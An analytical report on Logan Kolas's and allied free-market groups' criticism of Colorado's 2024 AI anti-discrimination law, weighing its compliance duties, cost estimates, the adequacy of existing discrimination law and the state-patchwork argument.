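# Logan Kolas's critique of the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 24-205)

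## Who Logan Kolas is and what the Colorado law said

Colorado Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act, or Colorado AI Act) was a state law about discrimination by artificial intelligence. It placed duties on companies that build or use software for decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, but it never took effect as written. Lawmakers first delayed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (Akin, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025), then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act). The replacement applies from January 1, 2027, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

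Logan Kolas, who works on technology policy at a free-market research group in Virginia, argued that the 2024 Act would be expensive to comply with and that its central terms were too vague. Many others made the same argument, sometimes in documents Kolas also signed, so it takes some care to separate Kolas's own claims from those of allies.

### Kolas's work and outlook

Kolas was an economic policy analyst at The Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank, and wrote there about state and local taxes, state budgets, labor markets and technology policy. Kolas later became Director of Technology Policy at the American Consumer Institute. In *New Hampshire Digital Choice Act*, Kolas (2026) described the institute's purpose as promoting consumer welfare by improving public understanding of how regulation affects "consumers in a free market".

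That document is written testimony to a committee of the New Hampshire House, dated January 13, 2026. It concerns data privacy, not AI, but it illustrates how Kolas approaches state technology law. Kolas wrote that Congress has never passed a federal privacy standard, so the states have filled the gap unevenly. In Kolas's view, California copies a "failed Euro-style approach", while Utah and Tennessee have taken "more measured steps" to balance privacy against innovation.

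Kolas also criticized Utah, however. He thought its legislature had made a mistake with a 2025 law on data sharing, and that New Hampshire's House Bill 1589 was about to repeat it. The bill would have let people who leave a social network take their "social graph data," which it defined to include connections and interactions. That would include other users' comments and likes, without those users' consent. Kolas pointed out that even the European Union exempts other people's data from this kind of download. He objected that the definition would make a consumer protection bill hurt consumers, and that a bad idea was spreading from state to state. He makes both arguments again in his criticism of Colorado.

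### Whom the 2024 Act covered

Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) called the Act the first US law to regulate high-risk AI comprehensively in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum. However, in its overview *A Deep Dive into Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, the National Association of Attorneys General counted Colorado as the second state with a major AI consumer protection law of any kind.

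The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* sets its scope through a series of definitions, starting with "consequential decision". This is a decision that has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets something in one of eight fields, or on its cost or terms. The fields are education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A "consumer" is any individual who lives in Colorado, including a job applicant.

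The Act defines a high-risk AI system as one that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor is something generated by an AI system that assists in making the decision and can alter its outcome. The term includes any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone uses as a basis for the decision.

If an employer buys a program to score résumés and a recruiter uses the scores as a basis for choosing whom to interview, the program is high-risk even though a human makes the final choice. Hiring is a consequential decision, and the score is a substantial factor in it because it is a prediction about the applicant that the recruiter relies on. The employer is a "deployer", a person doing business in Colorado that uses a high-risk system. The vendor is a "developer", a person doing business there that builds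 an AI system or substantially modifies one. Both definitions apply to businesses of any size. A company that alters someone else's system becomes a developer only if the change is deliberate and creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination.

Some of these definitions, which critics tend to call vague, are better described as broad. "Capable of altering the outcome" is easy enough to understand, but it covers any score that could change a decision, even if it never does. "Material" and "similarly significant" are harder to interpret because the Act does not define them. It is also hard to tell when a recruiter who glances at a score has used it "as a basis".

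The Act lists eighteen kinds of technology that do not count as high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, databases and spam filters, unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. The list adds little, because the definition of a high-risk system already leaves out tools that do neither, though it may still reassure a nervous business. An ordinary calculator would not even meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires a machine that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The Act also exempts systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", without the condition attached to the listed technologies.

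The Act had separate exemptions for several regulated industries. Insurers already subject to Colorado's separate insurance rule counted as fully compliant, as did banks and credit unions whose regulators examine them under equivalent AI requirements. The Act also did not cover systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved. Anyone who relied on one of these exemptions had to prove that it applied.

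The Act's requirements were aimed at "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as any condition in which the use of AI results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people on a protected ground. The grounds included race, sex, age, disability, religion, national origin, veteran status, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. Because the definition covered "impact", a system could violate the Act even if no one intended it to discriminate. But the differential treatment or impact had to be "unlawful", so not every difference in outcomes was a violation.

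The definition also excludes the use of AI solely to test for discrimination, or to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Some opponents particularly objected to the diversity exemption.

### Reasonable care and enforcement

The statute passed by the Colorado General Assembly would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, from February 1, 2026, to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have owed this duty only for the uses they intended and contracted for. The duty concerned a company's conduct, so a company would not automatically have breached it if its system discriminated.

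The Act gave companies that took certain steps a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in any enforcement case. To qualify, a developer had to supply the required documentation. A deployer had to run a risk management program, carry out yearly impact assessments (written reviews of a system's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination), and give consumers the required notices and appeals. To overcome the presumption, the attorney general would have to show that the company had not used reasonable care. Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip some of these steps if they met further conditions.

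One provision also covered systems that were not high-risk. It required any business offering an AI system intended to interact with consumers to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and a violation counted as an unfair trade practice. An accused company had a defense if it could prove that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology together with its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001. The attorney general could write detailed rules on most of these points but did not have to, so it was unclear how much guidance businesses would have before the start date.

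The Act gave individuals no right to sue under it. A rejected applicant could still bring a claim under existing discrimination law, where the company could not invoke the presumption of reasonable care. The Act might have generated documents of interest to plaintiffs' lawyers in such cases.

### The governor's reservations

Governor Polis signed the bill "with reservations", according to his statement, which The Dispatch quoted. He was concerned about the law's effect on "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements" in Colorado, and about a patchwork of different rules across the states. He hoped that signing the bill would further an important conversation, especially at the national level. According to an article from the University of Denver, he also warned of "a complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to revisit parts of the bill. Shortly afterwards, Polis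 said in a letter that legislators planned to revise the law, according to Orrick's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

Opponents of a law can rarely cite the person who signed it, but Kolas has twice cited Governor Jared Polis's statement on the Act. The statement is good evidence that doubts about the Act were not confined to free-market groups and that Polis expected it to change. It is weaker evidence about costs, because Polis was making a forecast in May 2024, before any company had tried to comply, and the passages that critics quote contain no figures.

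### What Kolas has put on record about Colorado

The critique attributable to Kolas seems to consist of one sentence in an op-ed, a signature on a joint letter and a paragraph in a co-written article. No testimony by Kolas on the Colorado bill has surfaced, nor has any analysis of the 2024 Act as detailed as the New Hampshire testimony on House Bill 1589.

Kolas wrote the Governing op-ed, *The Mess States Are Making of AI Regulation*, alone. Judging by the bills it discusses, it dates from mid-2024. It criticizes the number of state proposals. Kolas cited a trade association's count of more than 190 AI-related proposals in 2023, up 440 percent on the year before, and nearly 650 under consideration at the time of writing, many with different definitions of AI. Kolas argued that startups and small businesses could not be expected to cope with such a framework, and that the United States could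 lose its lead over China as a result.

Kolas mentioned Colorado once, writing that Polis "lamented" the effects that a recent measure might have on technological progress "but signed it anyway". He did not name the Act or mention any of its provisions, and he gave California and Hawaii more attention. Most of his argument would also apply to a clearly drafted Colorado law, since he objected to fifty states each writing their own laws.

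The joint letter, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), is much more specific. It is dated August 21, 2025 and addressed to Polis and both chambers of the legislature. Its signatories asked for a delay and "targeted improvements". They argued that terms such as "consequential decisions" and "substantial factor" needed clarifying, that the law could cover everyday, low-risk tools, and that the resulting paperwork would raise costs, particularly for small and mid-sized businesses. They attributed a warning about overwhelmed hiring departments to unnamed "legal experts" and gave no cost estimate.

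Nineteen people signed the letter, along with TechFreedom as an organization. Kolas is eighteenth on the list. The others include policy staff from free-market think tanks (including the Buckeye Institute, Kolas's former employer), representatives of the technology trade groups NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and several business executives. The letter doesn't name a drafter. Kolas's signature is solid evidence that Kolas endorsed the letter's claims, but it doesn't reliably show which of them Kolas would have made unprompted or thought most important.

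The sentence "Colorado can both protect consumers and champion innovation" appears in both the letter and an op-ed that Rutlege (2025), communications manager at the Independence Institute in Denver, published in Complete Colorado on the same day. The institute's president, Jon Caldara, is the letter's first signatory. The institute may have drafted the letter, or Rutlege may have borrowed the line from somebody else's draft.

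The op-ed is not a reliable guide to Kolas's opinions. In it, Rutlege complained about exemptions for "good" bias, an objection that is not in the letter, and offered New York and Texas as clearer models. The article Kolas co-wrote criticizes several New York measures and lists Texas among the states that have pushed Colorado's approach.

That article, R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, dates from early 2026 and has the harshest language about Colorado of anything Kolas wrote or signed. It accompanied the American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten*, a ranking of state AI policies that put the 2024 Act first. Kolas and the co-author called the law a "fiasco" and its mandates "open-ended", and put "algorithmic discrimination" in quotation marks. The letter from the previous August had asked Colorado to keep the "core goal" of protecting people from discriminatory decisions. The two positions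 are compatible, but a letter that needs twenty signatures is usually milder than what some of the signatories would write on their own.

The article also slightly overstates the support it gets from Polis, its best source. It says the Act's "ambiguous terms" prompted him to warn of a complex compliance regime, but the words it quotes from him are about reporting requirements and the effect on industry, not ambiguity. These are separate problems with different remedies, since a clear law can still require a lot of paperwork. Neither the article nor the 2024 op-ed explains in detail what a developer or deployer would have had to do, so the joint letter is the fullest statement on compliance costs that Kolas has endorsed.

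## Compliance burdens on companies that build or use AI

TechFreedom's August 2025 letter criticized the act's vague terms, its coverage of everyday tools and the cost of paperwork for smaller businesses. It also predicted that companies would adopt less AI and that Colorado firms would lose ground to competitors in states with lighter rules.

The signatories were right that the Act required a lot of recurring paperwork. Their argument about routine tools was weaker, and they were only partly right about small firms.

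### What developers and deployers had to do

*Senate Bill 24-205* mainly required developers of high-risk systems to tell their customers enough to use the systems lawfully. Developers had to describe a system's foreseeable uses, known harmful uses, and limitations, summarize the types of data used to train it, and explain how they had tested it for discrimination. They also had to supply, as far as feasible, whatever a customer needed for an impact assessment. A company that built a tool purely for its own use was exempt from this documentation, and no developer had to reveal trade secrets.

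The developer had to list on its website the types of high-risk systems it offered and explain how it managed the risk of discrimination. It had to update this statement within ninety days of a substantial modification. It also had to notify the attorney general and every known deployer within ninety days if it learned from its own testing that a system had probably discriminated, or if it received a credible report of discrimination from a deployer. According to Rice and colleagues, industry groups objected that developers are badly placed to discover what happens when customers use their systems. Rice and colleagues added that it may be hard to tell bias against one person from an illegal pattern.

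Deployers had more to do, because they deal directly with applicants, borrowers and tenants.

| Deployer's duty | When | Could a qualifying firm with under 50 employees skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care | Always | No |
| Run a risk management program | From the start date, with regular updates | Yes |
| Complete an impact assessment | On deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Yes |
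| Review each system for discrimination | Every year | Yes |
| Publish a website statement | From the start date, with periodic updates | Yes |
| Notify the consumer | Before the decision | No |
| Explain an adverse decision and offer correction and appeal | No fixed deadline | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering it | No |

The attorney general could also require a deployer to hand over its risk policy, assessments and records within ninety days. The deployer had to keep its assessments for at least three years after it stopped using the system.

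Several provisions limited the compliance work. A company could use one risk program for several systems and one assessment for a set of comparable systems. An assessment written for another law also counted if it was reasonably similar. Only a modification that met the Act's narrow definition triggered a new assessment. Critics sometimes missed this last limit. In the Common Sense Institute study *Unintended Costs*, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) wrote that businesses would need an assessment within ninety days of "any changes made to the system".

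### Routine tools

The signatories didn't name any everyday tool that the Act would have covered. The Act conditionally excluded the most likely candidates, such as spell-checkers and spam filters.

Young and colleagues opposed the Act, but when they sorted 31 uses of AI, they agreed that spell check, spam filtering, product suggestions and employee lunch schedules fell outside it. They marked 18 uses as consequential decisions. Most of these, such as screening résumés, deciding on mortgages and evaluating rental applications, are clearly important to the people concerned.

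Two others look like mistakes. Young and colleagues included choosing which ads to show a user and setting prices on shopping sites, but neither advertising nor retail goods is among the Act's eight fields, though an ad for a job or an apartment might be covered. They answered "maybe" for dating apps and for software that transcribes doctors' conversations with patients. If professional economists had this much trouble classifying ordinary products, business owners would have had trouble too. This supports the signatories' complaint about uncertainty better than anything in the letter does.

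The exemption for a "narrow procedural task" was also unclear. Software that copies dates and job titles from résumés into a database probably qualified, and software that ranks the applicants probably did not. A filter that hides every applicant without a particular license is harder to classify. The Act's defenders also disliked the phrase. Consumer Reports pointed out in *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law* (2025), a two-page brief for legislators, that the term was undefined and called it a loophole for companies that wanted to avoid disclosure. Business groups had the opposite concern, that vague wording would make the Act cover too much.

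### Small and mid-sized firms

A deployer could skip the duties marked "yes" in the table only if it met several conditions for as long as it used the system. It had to have fewer than fifty full-time-equivalent employees, not train the system on its own data, use the system as the developer intended, and give consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied.

One condition of the exemption requires that the system "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. Read literally, this would deny the exemption to a small firm whose software stops learning once the vendor has sold it, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

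Rice and colleagues reported that Connecticut Senator Maroney, whose bill was the model for Colorado's, explained the exemption as a response to small businesses' limited resources and frequent use of off-the-shelf tools. They also noted that a company's headcount may not reflect how risky its system is. A California bill would have exempted deployers from impact assessments only if they had fewer than 25 employees and their tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year.

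Nate Karren, a policy analyst and Kolas's colleague at the American Consumer Institute, thought the relief was inadequate. In a May 2025 column for Governing, *Why Colorado's Rethinking Its Burdensome AI Regulations*, he predicted "endless paperwork" and wrote that the carve-outs "ultimately leave most small businesses exposed to the full extent of the regulation". Kolas did not sign the column, and Karren did not give the number of businesses affected.

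Karren's claim is wrong about small deployers. A thirty-person company that bought a hiring tool and used it as sold would have been exempt from the risk program, the impact assessment, the yearly review and the website statement. If it had trained the tool on its own hiring records, it would have had to meet all four requirements. Karren is right about small developers, since the Act had no size exemption for them. A five-person startup selling hiring software would have owed its customers the same documentation as a large vendor.

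The letter's phrase "small and mid-sized" is easier to defend, because the act did not exempt a company with sixty employees, though the company's risk program only had to be reasonable for its "size and complexity".

### A 200-person employer with a résumé screener

The letter warned of overwhelmed hiring departments. *Colorado’s Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden*, by the employment law firm Littler, similarly described an "onerous burden on any employer doing business in Colorado". "Any employer" is too broad, because only employers that used AI in decisions about their workers or applicants would have owed any of the high-risk duties.

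Suppose a company with 200 employees buys résumé-scoring software. It receives 1,000 applications a year from Colorado residents and rejects 950 of them.

Before using the software, the company would collect the vendor's documentation and write a risk management policy. The policy would name the staff responsible for finding and reducing discrimination and would need to be reasonable in light of a recognized risk framework. If the company later bought a tool for promotions, the same policy could cover it.

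The company would then complete an impact assessment describing why it uses the software, what data the software takes in and what scores it produces, how well it performs, what risks of discrimination it poses and how staff monitor it. The vendor would supply much of this information, and the company could pay a third party to do the rest. The company would repeat the assessment every year.

The company would also have to check each year that the software was not discriminating. The Act did not prescribe a test, so the company might compare how often the software recommends men and women, or older and younger applicants, if it had the data. Rice and colleagues contrasted this flexibility with a New York City law that mandates specific audits and has drawn criticism for using inappropriate metrics. Choosing their own tests probably saves companies money, though civil society groups worried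 that it would let them clear themselves too easily.

Before the decision, all 1,000 applicants would get a notice with a plain-language description of the software and a contact address. The company could put the notice in its online application form, so each additional notice would cost almost nothing.

The 950 rejected applicants would take more work. The company would have to tell each one the principal reasons for the rejection, including how much the score contributed to it, what type of data the software processed and where the data came from. Each could also correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. If the software produced usable reasons, the company could automate most of the letters, but not the human reviews. If one rejected applicant in twenty appealed, recruiters would reconsider about 48 cases a year.

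Finally, the company would have to describe its high-risk systems on its website and, if it found that the software had discriminated, notify the attorney general within ninety days.

This is a real burden for a company that may have bought the software to save recruiters' time, but it is hard to call the burden overwhelming without knowing how many people would appeal. A firm with forty employees that met the conditions for the exemption would still have to explain rejections and hear appeals. The exemption removes costs that are not much lower for small firms than for large ones, and leaves those that grow with the number of applicants. That is sensible enough, although it does not help a small firm with the costs of having many applicants.

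### The cost estimates

No company ever had to comply with the 2024 Act, so all existing figures for the cost of compliance are forecasts.

The most prominent estimates come from Young and colleagues at the Common Sense Institute, who published their study in the same month as the letter. The institute, founded by business and community leaders, describes itself as non-partisan and a "leading voice for free enterprise". The researchers entered several assumptions into REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to calculate how much smaller Colorado's economy would be in 2030.

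| What Young and colleagues assumed | Fewer jobs in 2030 | Lower GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture investment falls 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture investment falls 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| The whole tech sector's growth falls about 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs rise 1% in six industries | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |
| Spending on human resources technology rises 10% | 1,480 | $171 million |

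The percentages for venture investment come from a 2018 paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They found that weekly venture deals fell by at least 17 percent after that law, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent. The GDPR covers almost every kind of personal data, so it is a doubtful proxy for a law about eight types of decision. Even the larger percentage reduces employment in Colorado by only 764 jobs in the model.

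Young and colleagues reached their figure of 30,359 lost jobs by applying the 40 percent drop to the growth of the entire technology sector, which they put at a fifth of the state's GDP. That raised the estimated job losses about fortyfold. They gave no evidence that a sector's growth falls in proportion to the size of its venture deals, and many technology companies neither raise venture capital nor sell anything the Act covered. Their summary also lists $8.9 billion as lost personal income, but the body of the study gives that figure for lost business sales and $4.1 billion for lost personal income.

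The estimate of 40,000 lost jobs also depends on an assumption by Young and colleagues that production costs would rise by 1 percent across finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They called this "highly conservative" and said they chose it partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a minimal cost could do significant damage. But 1 percent of a hospital's total spending is a lot for paperwork about some of its software. They also raised costs for the whole insurance industry, despite the Act's exemption for insurers. A 0.1 percent increase would presumably have produced about a tenth of the losses.

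The estimate for human resources is lower and closer to what an employer would have had to do. Young and colleagues cited figures from the research firm Gartner showing that employers spend an average of $2,810 per employee on human resources, with 8.4 percent of that going to technology. They guessed that the Act would raise the technology spending by 5 to 10 percent, or roughly $2,400 to $4,700 a year for the 200-person employer above.

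A second figure, about $20,000 per company, comes from an official California assessment that Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute reported in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). The figure is often credited to Rinehart himself, and Reason Foundation described it as his estimate of first-year costs under a California rule that resembles Colorado's law but applies to larger businesses. The economists who prepared the assessment assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to comply with the rule on automated decisions. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810. They expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much.

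The figure is only a rough guide to costs in Colorado. It covers a California rule that lets consumers opt out of automated decisions, which the 2024 Act did not itself require. But it counts programmers' hours and not the time recruiters would spend on appeals, and California estimated the cost of risk assessments separately, at 120 hours or $6,768 per business. Adding that cost to the figure gives about $29,000 to $40,000 for the first year. This is several times the amount implied by Young and colleagues' figures for human resources, which suggests that the costs were very uncertain.

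Rinehart thought the official numbers were too low, so he asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. For the rule on automated decisions, the estimates from Claude and Grok were 450 to 730 hours, while ChatGPT's were 80 to 300. Rinehart admitted that all the estimates were "heroic". Six months later, in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, Rinehart (2025) used four language models to estimate that a different California bill would cost individual firms $2 million to $6 million over a decade. California's official assumptions for its own rule imply about $50,000 to $120,000 over ten years, before discounting. The laws differ, but much of this wide gap must come from the method.

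Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had provided no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, even for the rules under the replacement law.

### Adoption and competition

In a survey that Crenshaw reported, one-third of small businesses said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with regulations like those in Colorado and California. These answers are predictions, and owners who have heard mainly about red tape may overestimate the burden.

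*Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers*, a 2026 opinion article in The Colorado Sun, repeated the $5.5 billion and 30,000-job figures and cited a Colorado Chamber Foundation report that the Act had helped start a "tech-exodus". If companies did leave, they left in anticipation of the Act, since it never bound them. Their departure would be a harm from passing the Act, but it would not show how much compliance would have cost.

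The signatories claimed that Colorado companies would be at a disadvantage to firms in other states, which is in tension with their claim in the same letter that those firms would feel pressure to follow Colorado's rules. A Texas lender competing for borrowers in Denver would have had the same duties as a local one, since both do business in Colorado. The disadvantage is more plausible in hiring, because a company based in Colorado probably recruits more of its staff there than a Texas rival does.

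### Costs to the people being scored

Consumer and labor groups replied that companies are not the only ones burdened, since someone who loses a job or a loan because of wrong data is already harmed and may never find out why. The brief from Consumer Reports describes hidden systems that scrape social media profiles, analyze facial expressions and generate risk scores that can "derail careers". The Colorado AFL-CIO, the Center for Democracy and Technology, ACLU Colorado and Towards Justice also backed the brief, according to Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law*.

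The groups also thought the Act was favorable to business, citing its exemption for small firms and its defense for companies that fixed their own violations. David Stauss, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, recalled that when the bill passed, "the big criticism was that it was an incredibly business-friendly bill", PYMNTS reported. The groups wanted to toughen it by requiring companies to test for violations of labor, privacy and consumer protection law as well, which would have added to compliance costs.

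Nobody has compared the Act's costs with its benefits. The groups put no dollar figure on the harm, and their main evidence was a survey in which large majorities wanted explanations of AI hiring decisions and a right to correct errors. The survey shows that people want these protections, but not how much they are worth. Young and colleagues acknowledged that they had generally left out effects on consumers, so their model could not have found a benefit from the Act however well it worked.

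The brief overstates its case in one place, where it says workers and consumers "have no recourse" against such systems. The web page announcing it is closer to the truth in saying they "often" have none. A rejected applicant could already sue under discrimination law, though applicants can't easily challenge a score they don't know exists.

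## Whether existing law is enough, and what Kolas would do instead

The people who signed the August 2025 letter, which TechFreedom published, also wrote, "In most cases, current law already protects consumers." This objection would apply even if compliance were cheap. A landlord who turns away tenants because of their race breaks the law with or without software, so on this view a separate duty for AI adds cost but little protection. The signatories did not name any statute.

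Kolas had made a similar point about six weeks before Polis signed the 2024 Act. To rebut the idea that AI had developed without regulation, Hederman and Kolas (2024) wrote in *A Healthcare World Reimagined* that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and some state privacy laws already regulated the use of AI to evaluate people for credit, jobs, insurance and housing.

*AI Policy Contagion*, the 2026 R Street article by Kolas and a co-author, adds support for the argument. It cites surveys by the attorneys general of Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Jersey of the consumer protection and civil rights laws that already apply to AI. This is good evidence because all three are Democrats and not natural allies of a free-market institute.

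### What existing law reaches

An employer who rejects women because they are women discriminates intentionally. An employer can also break the law through "disparate impact", using a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others. Suppose résumé software marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and so passes 60 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women. Nobody told the software to consider sex, but the women may still have a claim unless the employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.

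This doctrine matters for AI because software can pick up such patterns from old hiring data without anyone intending it. In *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) examined how existing law applies to AI in several of the fields the 2024 Act covered. They found that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact when an employer uses AI. The Fair Housing Act does the same for tenant-screening software, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under that law.

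President Trump has ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as the law allows. As Brennen and colleagues pointed out, the order changes neither the statutes nor the Supreme Court's precedents. Rejected applicants can still sue, though federal agencies will presumably give them less help.

The largest gap in existing law is in insurance. Most states do not stop insurers from using data that merely correlates with a protected characteristic, according to Brennen and colleagues. But Colorado banned this in 2021, and the 2024 Act left insurers under that earlier rule, so the gap is a weak argument for the Act.

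The signatories could also have pointed to the word "unlawful" in the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which seems to mean that other laws determine which discrimination is illegal. If so, the Act banned very little that was previously legal.

That reading is awkward for some of Kolas's allies, because opponents can't easily argue both that the Act repeated existing law and that it departed from it. Reason Foundation's *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* objects that the Act's definition "departs substantially from current anti-discrimination law". The new part of the Act was what the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) called a "general duty of care", which would have required companies to look for discrimination before anybody complained.

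### How people would find out

Defenders of the Act replied that people can't use these laws if they don't know that a company used an algorithm to judge them. In 2025 the privacy group EPIC opposed a rival Colorado bill, which it said "merely reiterates existing law" and offers no real protections. EPIC regarded the most important parts of the Act as the rights to know that a company is using an AI system in a consequential decision, to get an explanation, and to see and correct the data.

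EFF, a digital rights group, made a related argument for impact assessments, saying that they make companies look for problems, whereas ordinary enforcement starts when an affected person comes forward. Brennen and colleagues, who were not arguing for any particular policy, similarly concluded that state consumer protection laws generally apply after harm has occurred and do not require audits or impact assessments.

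The defenders' argument about notice is much stronger for hiring than for loans. Lenders already have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau emphasized in 2023 that this requirement applies when they use AI. A rejected borrower would therefore have learned little from an extra explanation under Colorado law. But an employer generally owes a rejected job applicant no explanation unless it relied on something like an outside background check.

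Even in hiring, notice would not have solved the whole problem. The woman in the example above would have learned that the software marked her down for a gap in employment. She still wouldn't have known that it passed twice as many men, a fact she would need for a disparate impact claim. The company's yearly review might have revealed the pattern, but the company had to give its records to the attorney general on request, not to her. The Act's notices would have been most useful to people whose data was wrong.

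The Act's supporters knew it had gaps. In a letter to legislators, Consumer Reports and its allies asked them to let consumers sue companies that broke the new rules. They also wanted companies to test whether their systems measured what they were supposed to. Discrimination law does little about a hiring tool that is equally bad for everyone, and Brennen and colleagues noted that the Act did not require developers to test for accuracy.

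The signatories were mostly right about what the law already forbids, but they did not explain how violations would be detected, at least for jobs and apartments. That gap is a clearer reason to require notice and explanation than to require every document in the Act, since a legislature could have adopted notice and explanation without all the documents.

### Effects on other states

The letter's point about pressure on businesses outside Colorado was part of a broader argument that the state's approach would "inevitably influence" national standards. R Street had warned of this as soon as the Act passed, writing in *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* that the law could "open the floodgates".

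The Act would have put pressure on businesses outside Colorado, but more on some than others. An Ohio company selling hiring software to employers in Denver would have had to document its product, and would have had little reason not to give the same documents to customers elsewhere. An employer with offices in ten states could have limited its notices and appeals to Colorado residents. The Act's widest effect outside Colorado would have been on vendors' documentation, which is a milder effect than forcing them to sell a different product.

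It is also plausible that states copy each other, since Colorado itself had followed Connecticut's bill. The harder question is whether Colorado's version spread.

### The AI Terrible Ten

The American Consumer Institute and R Street jointly published *The AI Terrible Ten*, which ranked the Act first. The executive summary does not name the authors. *AI Policy Contagion*, which Kolas wrote with a co-author, calls it "our" report. This suggests that Kolas helped write it, though "our" could also refer to the two writers' organizations. It is safest to treat the study as the institute's view and the article's passage about it as Kolas's own.

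The American Consumer Institute sorted state proposals into ten categories, such as automation taxes and bans on AI mental health care, and picked the worst example or two in each. Colorado's law represents the category "'AI Fairness' & Anti-Bias Laws". Six categories include a law that a governor had signed, and the others contain only proposals. The institute presented the list as covering 2025, although Colorado passed its law in 2024. The summary contains no scores or weights, so the order is a matter of judgment.

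Kolas and the co-author based Colorado's ranking partly on the claim that other states were copying its law. They wrote that algorithmic discrimination bills "continue to spread" and could entangle companies in "European-style regulation", and they named Texas and South Carolina as states that had pushed Colorado's model. In *Louisiana's AI bills should avoid the pitfalls of the 'Terrible Ten'*, Bendily cited another example, a Louisiana bill that "mirrors Colorado's regulatory structure". Bendily works at the Pelican Institute, whose chief executive signed the August 2025 letter.

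Texas is a poor example of Colorado's approach spreading to other states. According to Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, even the study acknowledged that Texas lawmakers had revised a bill that first resembled broader proposals elsewhere. Texas considered something like Colorado's approach but dropped one of its most contested parts, and under the final law disparate impact alone is not enough to show an intent to discriminate.

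Bendily's quotations from the study also show a tension in the argument about existing law, since private lawsuits can replace regulation only if someone brings them. The study criticizes a Florida proposal for exposing AI companies to "an over-eager plaintiff's bar". In *AI Policy Contagion*, however, Kolas and the co-author listed the "very active trial bar" among the reasons new laws are unnecessary, with the qualification "for better or worse".

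### Is there a patchwork?

Critics of state regulation usually cite the number of bills. The study's count was more than 600 in 2024 and more than 1,200 in 2025, according to Texas Policy Research. Totals vary a lot with the counting method. In early 2026, Kolas and a co-author counted more than 1,500 bills with some connection to AI, while the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) gives just over 800 for that year's session.

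Hayden (2026) counted laws instead in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies. States considered 1,136 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 136, only 26 of which directly regulated AI companies. Hayden also examined 276 laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33 (12 percent), from 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers. Hayden concluded that this "hardly constitutes a dangerous 'patchwork'" and that the states shared similar concerns, such as transparency and safety.

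This usefully corrects the bill counts, since most of the bills will never become law. But the 12 percent is low partly because the 276 laws include state budgets and bans on sexual deepfakes. Hayden also counted 69 AI consumer protection laws in 28 states, so the figure of 33 depends heavily on what qualifies as a rule for developers or deployers.

States that share a goal can still impose different duties. Connecticut and Minnesota let consumers opt out of certain automated profiling, and Connecticut also requires impact assessments. Illinois bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for race when they analyze applicants' data. A national employer has to deal with each of these requirements separately. A single broad law like Colorado's may also cost more to follow than a dozen narrow ones, so counting laws doesn't measure the cost of compliance.

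Hayden is closer to Kolas on whether new discrimination laws are needed. Hayden wrote that laws on algorithmic discrimination "at best" restate that already illegal conduct remains illegal when AI is involved. Hayden also accepted that a carefully written federal law could override some state rules.

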